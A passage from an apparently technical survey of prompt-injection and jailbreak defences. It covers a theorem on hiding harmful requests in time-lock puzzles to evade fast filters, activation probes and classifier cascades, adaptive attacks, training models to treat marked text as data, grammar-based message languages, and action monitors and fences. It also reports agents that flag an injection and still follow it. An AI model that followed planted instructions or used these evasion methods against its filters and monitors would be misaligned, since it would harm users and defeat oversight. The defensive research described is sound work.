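- A fairly simple program can generate innocent prompts, and it generates many different ones.
- The filter passes almost all of these innocent prompts.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. If the model takes about t steps per token, the filter takes far fewer than tᵋ, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. The full proof uses the squaring puzzle and assumes that it is secure.

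The filter's developers may query the model as often as they like during training, but the filter cannot look inside it.

Under these assumptions, there is a model and a way of generating harmful prompts such that any fast filter flags harmful and innocent prompts at nearly the same rate. A filter that flags 1 per cent of innocent prompts, for example, flags about 1 per cent of harmful ones. Unlike the results on undecidable policies, this theorem limits recall directly.

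The proof relies on a language model picking its words partly at random. Someone who has the same generator can work backwards from a prompt to the random numbers behind it. Ball and colleagues replace those numbers with a time-lock puzzle that contains the harmful request. The resulting text reads like an innocent prompt, and the puzzle looks random to a filter with too little time to solve it. They build the model to recover the puzzle, solve it and answer the request. On nearly all innocent prompts, it behaves exactly like an ordinary model.

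The theorem restricts only the filter's running time, so it covers both finite automata and learned classifiers. An automaton takes one step per character, and a small classifier does far less computation than a large model. Adding rules or improving the training data would not help. An automaton could avoid this limit by storing the verdict on every prompt up to some length, but the look-up table would again be enormous. The obstacle is the filter's running time rather than its place in the Chomsky hierarchy, because a filter that had enough time to run the model would find the harmful prompts.

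Two variants of the theorem also rule out filters that are slower than the model. They rely on weaker cryptographic assumptions but require the model to cooperate with the attacker. The one-way functions in the table are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

| Version | Assumption | Filters ruled out | The model's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lock | Secure time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model | Opens the puzzle |
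| Secret key | One-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time | Shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Public key | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time | Holds the private key that matches a public one |

In the public-key version, the attacker and the filter both know the public key, so the attacker needs no secret. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such cooperation may be uncommon today.

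### What the theorem says about real models

The theorem shows only that some models cannot be protected by a fast prompt filter. Developers do not normally build models that open puzzles hidden in the randomness of a prompt. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason for caution, but not evidence about any particular language model.

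Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* presents the result as covering every filter-based system, which overstates the theorem. The article also reports that later work got prompts past the filters of several deployed systems by exploiting the gap in computing power between filter and model.

A developer could check the model's answer instead of the prompt. This works if harm is easy to recognise in the answer, even when it can't be detected from the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove that checking answers can fail when harm is hard to judge, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients.

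A monitor that reads the model's internal states might find a hidden request that external filters miss, because the model in the proof has to decode the request before answering it. But nobody has proved that it would, and someone who built a model to hide requests could try to hide them from the monitor too.

### How an activation probe works

An activation probe reads the protected model's hidden states, as the role probes do, but developers can train it to detect attacks instead of roles. A linear probe works like Corll's SVM, except that it applies its learned weights to the numbers in the hidden state instead of to fragments of text.

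Developers train the probe on labelled texts, as they would a text classifier, but they first run the model on each text and give the probe the resulting hidden states. Training the probe does not change the model.

Probes add little computation because the model computes its hidden states anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

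However, the developer needs access to the hidden states, which companies selling closed models usually do not provide. When they don't, *DriftNet* (2026) describes an alternative detector that uses only the log of an agent's actions.

### Testing probes on unfamiliar datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on 18 public datasets containing 105,000 texts, 47 per cent of them malicious. Each probe's input was the hidden state at the last token of the user's message. When the training and test texts came from the same datasets, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996.

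Fomin then left out each dataset in turn, trained on the others and tested on the one left out. The AUROC fell to 0.912, and across four models the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Results on a single dataset could vary even more between models. The probe on Llama detected 98.9 per cent of the attacks in InjecAgent, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

A likely reason is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign texts, so a probe can do well by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the same hidden states 89.1 per cent of the time. But Fomin does not claim to prove that this causes the whole drop. Removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets hardly changed the results of a related classifier, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just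 the Injection* (2026) traces a similar shortcut in agents to the position, length and formatting of the text.

Fomin also used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge by asking it whether a text was an attack. At a false-positive rate of 3.5 per cent, the probe detected 68.2 per cent of indirect injections and the judge detected 46.0 per cent. The probe was not trained on the dataset used for testing, so this is a fairly demanding test. But it was trained on other collections of attacks, while the judge had only its instructions, and an 8-billion-parameter judge is small by current standards. Across four wordings of its instructions, the judge's recall ranged from 11 to 93 per cent, and its false-positive rate from 1.4 to 18.9 per cent.

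The probe did worse than Llama Guard on openly harmful requests, however, catching 64.7 per cent of them compared with 97.4 per cent at a similar false-positive rate. Gupta and Tembey compare five ways of reading the model's internals, including one that tracks the model's attention, and note that they may respond differently to the same injection.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier cascade

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a system to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It targets jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. A linear probe scores every conversation while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, the system calls a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads both the prompt and the answer. The final score weights the probe at 55 per cent and the classifier at 45 per cent.

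In this arrangement, called a cascade, an alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so the probe can be sensitive without causing many refusals. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal. The first version of these classifiers refused 0.38 per cent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1 per cent to computation, down from 23.7 per cent for the first version.

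Each training label described a whole exchange, but the probe had to score every token as it arrived. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 per cent on that shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores, so that the probe could score the opening as harmless and raise its score only when harm appeared. They also averaged the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens to prevent one unusual token from setting off an alarm.

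Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the system. In roughly 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability and no single method that worked on all eight target questions. This was the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities of any version, but one discovery is weak evidence of an improvement. An earlier cascade without a probe had 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, and at that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one or none almost half the time. The new system needs about an eighth of the earlier cascade's computation, which is a much clearer improvement.

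Anthropic also argues that a model's internal states are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible, but the announcement includes no experiment that tests it separately.

### Long inputs, stories and adaptive attacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. The paper reports that a probe trained on short prompts can fail on long ones. A standard linear probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, missed 99.1 per cent of the attacks in very long inputs.

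Averaging token scores dilutes a short harmful passage. If ten tokens score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94, which is well below a threshold of 0. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. They trained it only on short prompts, yet it missed just 3.0 per cent of the long attacks. Training a different probe on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

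The tests also included a cascade, which uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8 per cent of cases went to Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars were wide.

The selected probe still missed 42.5 per cent of cyberattack requests that another language model had rewritten as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7 per cent. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting the prompt to the defence. So reading the model's internal states does not by itself solve the problem that role-play poses for pattern filters.

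Reflection AI reported better results with its Iris Cyber Probe in November 2026. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe, which has about 350,000 parameters and reads the hidden states of a model with 501 billion. It updates a fixed-size memory at every token, rather like a finite automaton that reads hidden states instead of characters.

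Alfano and colleagues labelled individual passages rather than whole conversations, so that the probe could learn where harm occurs. They set its threshold to flag at most 5 per cent of a set of deliberately difficult benign conversations. At that threshold, the probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, detected 72.7 per cent. Running the probe on an additional graphics processor reduced the main model's output speed by 0.6 per cent.

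The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the same labelling procedure produced both its training data and the test data. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks adapted to the model, and estimate that the probe would cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. Those attackers had not adapted to the probe, however, so the rate may rise if they do.

### Training a model to treat marked text as data

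Another internal defence is to train the model to ignore instructions planted in data. The application marks which part of the input is the user's instruction and which is data. Developers train the model on examples in which the data contain an extra instruction and the correct answer follows only the user's. For example, if the user asks for a summary of a kettle review and the review says "Reply in French", the correct answer is an English summary.

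Most methods of this kind change the model's parameters. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, leave the model unchanged and place five new tokens before the input. Training adjusts only the roughly 20,000 numbers that represent these tokens. A developer can leave the tokens out when the data are trustworthy, and the model then behaves exactly as before.

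On a benchmark of over 31,000 examples, attacks succeeded 0.24 per cent of the time against the five tokens, averaged over four models. They succeeded 0.20 to 0.51 per cent of the time against methods that retrain the model, and over 11 per cent of the time against defences that only add warnings or similar text to the prompt. But when attackers used the model's internal calculations to optimise their wording, they succeeded 48.8 per cent of the time against the five tokens and 95.2 per cent of the time without a defence.

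A low attack success rate can also hide a loss of usefulness. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes three things a model can do with a question inserted into a document. If the task is to translate the document, the model may translate the question along with the rest, answer it, or leave it out. Only answering it counts as following an injection, but leaving it out makes the translation incomplete. A test that measures only attack success would not detect the omission.

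Newer commercial models also resist many fixed attacks but do much worse against adaptive ones. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as web-browsing agents, mostly with injections found on real websites. The original injections achieved the attacker's goal in 0.5 to 4.0 per cent of tasks. An automated attacker that had up to 64 attempts per task, and could revise the injection after each failure, succeeded in 30.7 per cent of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2 per cent against GPT-5.5, and 78.8 to 95.4 per cent against the other five. These figures describe whole models, so they do not show how much any particular training method contributed.

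### Detecting an injection and still following it

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also gave fifteen models the same attacked pages in two tests. The models had to say whether a page contained an injection in one test, and carry out a user's task on that page in the other. In 74.15 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the detection test.

The share is high partly because strong models flag nearly every attacked page when asked to. Sonnet 5's published scores imply that it flagged about 98 per cent of attacked pages in one page format, but it both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74 per cent of pages, compared with 1.97 per cent for GPT-5.5. These rates are not comparable with the success rates above, because here another model judged whether the agent followed the injection, while the earlier test checked whether the attacker's goal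 was met.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a similar gap in agents that call tools. A model may represent a risk internally, or even mention it, and still make the unsafe tool call. A developer can use this information about the risk by letting a probe or a separate detection call stop the agent, instead of relying on the agent to stop itself.

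### Pattern filters, text classifiers and internal defences compared

| Defence | What it reads | Extra cost in use | What developers can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter with classical rules | Characters | One automaton step per character | Its verdict on every possible string, and whether new rules cover everything the old ones did |
| Text classifier | Tokens, sometimes with the user's request | A second model, with about 8 billion operations per token at 4 billion parameters | Usually no useful guarantee for new texts, only measured error rates |
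| Activation probe | The protected model's hidden states | About 377,000 operations per token in the Gemma example | Usually no useful guarantee for new texts, only measured error rates |
| Training to separate instructions from data | The whole input, with its markers | None, or a few extra tokens | No guarantee that the model will ignore a new injection, only measured attack success |

Ball and colleagues' theorem applies to pattern filters and to text classifiers that run much faster than the model. It does not cover probes or training, because these work inside the model.

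Developers can combine these defences and keep any guarantee they have proved for a pattern filter, provided that the system blocks every prompt the filter blocks. If the five-state automaton provably blocks every text containing abac, the combined system does too, whatever the probe's score. However, a filter that flags 0.5 per cent of benign messages and a probe that flags 1 per cent will together flag up to 1.5 per cent. Using the pattern filter as the first stage of a cascade like Anthropic's would save computation, but the system would no longer be certain to block texts containing abac, because the second stage can overrule the first.

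## Restricting the input language and checking actions

Pattern filters, classifiers and probes all accept any text and search it for attacks. LangSec instead recommends that developers define the inputs a program needs and reject everything else. This works well for messages with a fixed format, but even a strict format can have a field for ordinary sentences. In that case, developers can limit what the program reading them can do.

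### The LangSec design rules

Momot and colleagues describe LangSec as a standard process in which developers write a grammar for the acceptable input, keep it as simple as the job allows, and check the whole input against the grammar before any other code acts on it. LangSec also requires, as discussed earlier, that both ends of an exchange have equivalent parsers.

Input languages should be simple because an attacker who finds a bug in a parser can use whatever computing power the parser has. *LANGSEC explained in a few slogans* summarizes this as "The power that is not there cannot be hijacked." Sassaman and colleagues treat this power as a privilege, which developers should grant as sparingly as access to files. A format that does not need nesting should not allow it, and its parser should be a finite automaton.

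Checking the whole input first prevents a program from acting on part of a bad message. Suppose the kettle shop's program charges the customer as soon as it reads the price, then finds that the quantity is invalid. It has already charged for an order it should have rejected. Momot and colleagues call this mixture of checking and processing "shotgun parsing".

They also reviewed 47 vulnerabilities reported in the OpenSSL library between January 2015 and June 2016, and estimated that LangSec's rules would have prevented 35. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to accepting invalid input. They favour the method and were judging in hindsight, but their findings suggest that input handling caused more of the library's problems than cryptography did.

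A list of allowed inputs can be very short. If the shop only needs a colour and a quantity, it can accept only strings that match `^(red|blue) kettle, [1-9]$`, where `[1-9]` stands for one digit from 1 to 9. Only 18 strings match, and the shop rejects any other input, including an attacker's.

In principle, a list of forbidden inputs could define the same filter as a list of allowed inputs, because the complement of a regular language is regular. But if developers forget an attack, a list of forbidden inputs lets it through, whereas if they forget a legitimate order, a list of allowed inputs blocks it. The second mistake is usually less dangerous, and it is easier to discover because a customer will probably complain.

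### A message language for agents

Software agents often exchange messages in plain language or loosely restricted JSON. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) proposes a stricter alternative, the Common Business Communication Language. Every message is a bracketed list that starts with a known word, as in `(tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm")`. CBCL has eight core message types, including `tell`, `ask` and `reply`.

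Agents can add message types while they are running by sending each other definitions, which are also CBCL messages. A named set of definitions is called a dialect. For example, a kettle shop's dialect could define `order-kettle` so that the message

`(lang shop (order-kettle "red"))`

expands to

`(tell @warehouse (order :item "kettle" :colour "red"))`

O'Connor keeps CBCL within the deterministic context-free languages. Regular languages are too weak because messages can contain other messages. General context-free languages allow nesting, but their grammars can be ambiguous, so two parsers may build different trees from one message. Every deterministic context-free language has an unambiguous grammar, and parser equivalence is still decidable for this class. With context-sensitive languages, even recognising a valid message would take too much computation in the worst case.

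This is not quite the minimal class that supports both nesting and parser equivalence, although O'Connor calls it that. Visibly pushdown languages, which O'Connor uses in an extension that restricts the shape of messages, form a smaller class with both properties.

Each new dialect has to satisfy three invariants:

- **R1, no recursion.** A definition cannot refer to itself, either directly or through other definitions.
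- **R2, resource bounds.** A dialect must declare its limits, which can be at most 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and one second of verification time.
- **R3, core preservation.** A dialect cannot redefine any of the eight core message types.

These invariants alone do not keep the language deterministic, because combining two deterministic context-free languages can produce a nondeterministic one. The `lang` tag solves this problem. It comes before the dialect's name, which is unique, so the parser can select the right grammar before it reads the rest of the message.

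O'Connor proved 176 theorems about CBCL in the proof-checking language Lean. They show that the parser always finishes and accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows. They also show that the check for R1 finds every cycle of definitions, that bounded expansion always stops, and that installing a valid dialect keeps the language deterministic context-free.

The proofs do not cover the program intended for practical use, which is a separate implementation in Rust. O'Connor tests its parser against one extracted from the Lean proofs, but tests could miss a difference between them. The time limit during expansion and the system that spreads dialects between agents are also implemented but not proved. The Rust program takes under 400 nanoseconds to process a simple message.

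The restrictions rule out some useful checks. A CBCL dialect cannot add up the items on an invoice or confirm that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation. Developers have to write ordinary application code for these checks.

### Templates that prevent injection

Programs often build a message by inserting a user's text into a blank in a template. Alata and Gimenez, in *Towards programming languages free of injection-based vulnerabilities by design*, ask when the template can prevent an injection. They represent the developer's intent as a sequence of one or more grammar symbols that should fill the blank. A template is intent-equivalent to that intent if the intent fits the blank and the strings that make the whole message valid are exactly those the intent allows.

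Their example uses the rules S → aSb and S → cd, which generate the strings aⁿcdbⁿ. In the template `aa_cdbbb`, the underscore marks a blank that only a single a can fill, because there are three b's. If the developer intended an a, the template is intent-equivalent, and a user cannot insert anything else without making the message invalid.

In the template `aa_cd_bb`, the developer wants an a in the first blank and a b in the second, which gives the valid string aaacdbbb. A user who controls both blanks can instead insert aa and bb, which gives aaaacdbbbb, also a valid string. The template is therefore not intent-equivalent.

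An algorithm can always check intent-equivalence for regular grammars. It can also check it for LR(k) grammars, a deterministic kind that covers many real formats, if the developer intends one symbol per blank. For context-free grammars in general, the problem is undecidable unless the intent contains only terminals, the symbols that appear in finished strings.

Alata and Gimenez call a grammar intent-secure if every template for a given intent is intent-equivalent to it. They prove that no infinite regular language has a grammar that is intent-secure for all intents of a given length. An automaton that accepts infinitely many strings must contain a loop, so a user can sometimes insert two copies of a piece where the developer expected one. For example, a developer might write `red,_` and expect one more colour, but a user can fill the blank with `blue,white` and still produce a valid list.

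A context-free list can be safer than a regular one, which qualifies LangSec's advice to choose the simplest language. Alata and Gimenez recommend giving every grammar rule its own opening and closing symbols. The list template could then be `[red, [_, <white>]]`, where square brackets mark the earlier items and angle brackets mark the last. A user cannot add an item through the blank (`_`), because the brackets would no longer match.

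The extra symbols make a grammar intent-secure for one blank and an intent of one symbol. They cannot do this for two blanks, where Alata and Gimenez prove that no infinite context-free language is intent-secure. If the language ignores everything after a comment mark, a user can also defeat the method by supplying new closing brackets and commenting out the developer's. At the LangSec workshop in 2026, Alata and Gimenez presented JunId, a faster algorithm for a calculation used to find injection flaws in source code.

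None of this secures the wording of a prompt. In the template "Summarise this review: _", the developer expects any text, so an injection is one of the expected strings. The template is intent-equivalent, but the model may still follow the injection.

### Checking what the model produces

Developers can often restrict a model's output more tightly than its input. A structured output is a reply in a fixed format, such as JSON with specified fields. A tool call is a request to run another program, also written in a fixed format. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono call both "highly amenable to formalization-based approaches". By this they mean specifying properties the output must have and checking them, rather than relying on the model's judgement or on people to review everything.

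Maitai, a company that hosts models and routes requests to them, analysed its customers' traffic and found that about 21 per cent of requests involved structured outputs and 33 per cent involved tool calls, with little overlap. So roughly half the requests had a format to check, though one company's customers may not be typical.

A developer can check the types of the fields, such as requiring an age to be a whole number. A program has to do this check because the model may not produce the format it was asked for. Another method combines the model with a pushdown automaton so that the model produces only strings in the automaton's language. Von Hippel and Miyazono also suggest policies for tools, such as never deleting data from a database or making at most 100 weather requests per second. If a policy is too hard to enforce, a developer can run the tool in isolation, for example on a temporary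 copy of the database.

The paper calls for research and does not test these measures. A correctly formatted tool call can still be inappropriate. The call `refund(order=17)` has the same form whether the shop's owner requested the refund or an injected email triggered it. To prevent the second kind of refund, the system needs a rule about when refunds are allowed.

### Exact monitors for named actions

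Besides guards, Amer and colleagues study monitors. Before a running program takes each action, a monitor decides whether to allow the action or stop the program. A trace is the sequence of actions the program has taken so far.

A policy for a monitor is a set of forbidden finite traces, which Amer and colleagues call Bad. The empty trace is never in Bad, and if a trace is in Bad, so is every longer trace that begins with it. An exact monitor stops the program just before its trace would enter Bad, and never stops it otherwise.

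They prove in Theorem 2 that an exact monitor exists if and only if Bad is decidable. This resembles the theorem about guards, but a ban that is undecidable for a guard can be easy for a monitor to enforce. If Bad consists of all traces that contain a banned action, the monitor only has to check the next action against a list.

No guard can determine for every program whether it will ever print "red kettle" or issue a refund. A monitor can prevent refunds without predicting them, by letting the program run and stopping it only if it tries to issue one.

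Finite automata are useful here because they can read actions instead of characters. A ban on refunds needs two states, one for a permitted trace and one for a forbidden trace. A ban on refunds after the agent reads an outside email needs a third state to record that it has read one. A rule that refunds must never outnumber orders needs a counter, for the same reason that checking nested brackets does.

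The guarantee for banned actions holds only if someone specifies those actions and the monitor can check every action and stop it before it takes effect. The guarantee fails if, for example, an agent can also issue refunds through a browser that the monitor does not control. A monitor that can only stop a program cannot ensure that the program does something, such as answer every customer.

Exact monitoring can also be impossible when the harm lies in the text an agent sends. Suppose an agent writes a message one character at a time and then sends it, all through ordinary actions. If the policy forbids sending any string in a set B, the monitor must decide whether the finished message belongs to B before allowing the agent to send it. Amer and colleagues prove that no exact monitor exists for this policy if B is undecidable.

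The developer could ban all messages, but this would block harmless ones too. If the recipient is another program and the harm comes from an action it takes later, a monitor could instead watch the recipient and stop that action.

### Free text inside a valid message

The main objection to securing language-model systems with grammars is that a valid message can still contain an injection. CBCL accepts any sentence between the quotation marks in `(tell @bob "...")`. If Bob is a language model, it reads that sentence after the parser has finished and may follow any instructions in it. O'Connor argues that CBCL addresses prompt injection because its parser never confuses instructions with data, but acknowledges that CBCL guarantees safe syntax and not agreement about meaning.

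Developers can keep untrusted free text away from the model that chooses actions. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) divide an agent into two parts. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot choose actions. It can pass only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to a second model, which chooses the actions.

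In Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent, the quarantined model turns each product review into two whole numbers, which rate its support for the product and its relevance. An instruction hidden in a review may change the numbers, but the second model never reads the instruction. They also limit the length of lists, because a long list of numbers could encode text. In tests with shopping, calendar and bug-fixing agents, the attack success rate fell to zero. They did not try to prevent misleading values, so a false review could still persuade the agent to buy a bad kettle.

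A second approach lets the model read free text but takes away tools that an attacker could exploit. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents that fix a plan before they read any untrusted content. Suppose Alice asks such an agent to summarise an email. The agent has her account number in memory and can fetch web pages. If the email contains an injection, the model might put the number in a request to the attacker's website.

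The monitor can prevent this by withdrawing the web tool when the agent reads the email. Dongol calls this a fence. If the model still attempts the request, the monitor denies it. The summary does not require the web, so Alice still gets it.

Dongol defines security by comparing the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never follows instructions in untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to distinguish two values of the user's private data, they could also distinguish them by sending some input to the reference agent. This definition permits intended disclosures. For example, if an assistant's job is to send Alice's calendar to anyone requesting a meeting, an injection that makes it send the same calendar does not make it insecure.

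Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan relatively secure if, by the first untrusted read, it has permanently removed every tool an injection can call. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, and that private data and the monitor's responses do not affect when the model obeys an injection. It also assumes that the attacker can see the content and order of messages but not their timing, and that every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor. Dongol checked the proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

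The fence can make an agent less useful. An agent that has lost the tool for sending messages cannot answer the email, even if Alice wants it to. Relative security does not measure this loss, so a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure.

Approvals can restore some uses, but their safety depends on their wording. If Alice approves the agent's next message without fixing its content, an injection can make the agent send her private data in that message. If she approves the exact message, the monitor blocks any other. Even then, an attacker who sees when messages arrive may learn whether a private value is identical to the approved message.

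*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a programming language for agents in which sensitive tools check the labels on the data they receive before they run. Its Lean proofs cover the program that calls the model, so they apply to every agent written in the language.

Dongol's theorem covers leaks but not hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent act without revealing anything. A monitor that bans named actions can prevent some hijacking, such as an unwanted refund. But neither that monitor nor the fence guarantees that Alice receives an accurate summary. The email could cause the model to write a false one, and showing Alice a summary is part of the agent's plan.
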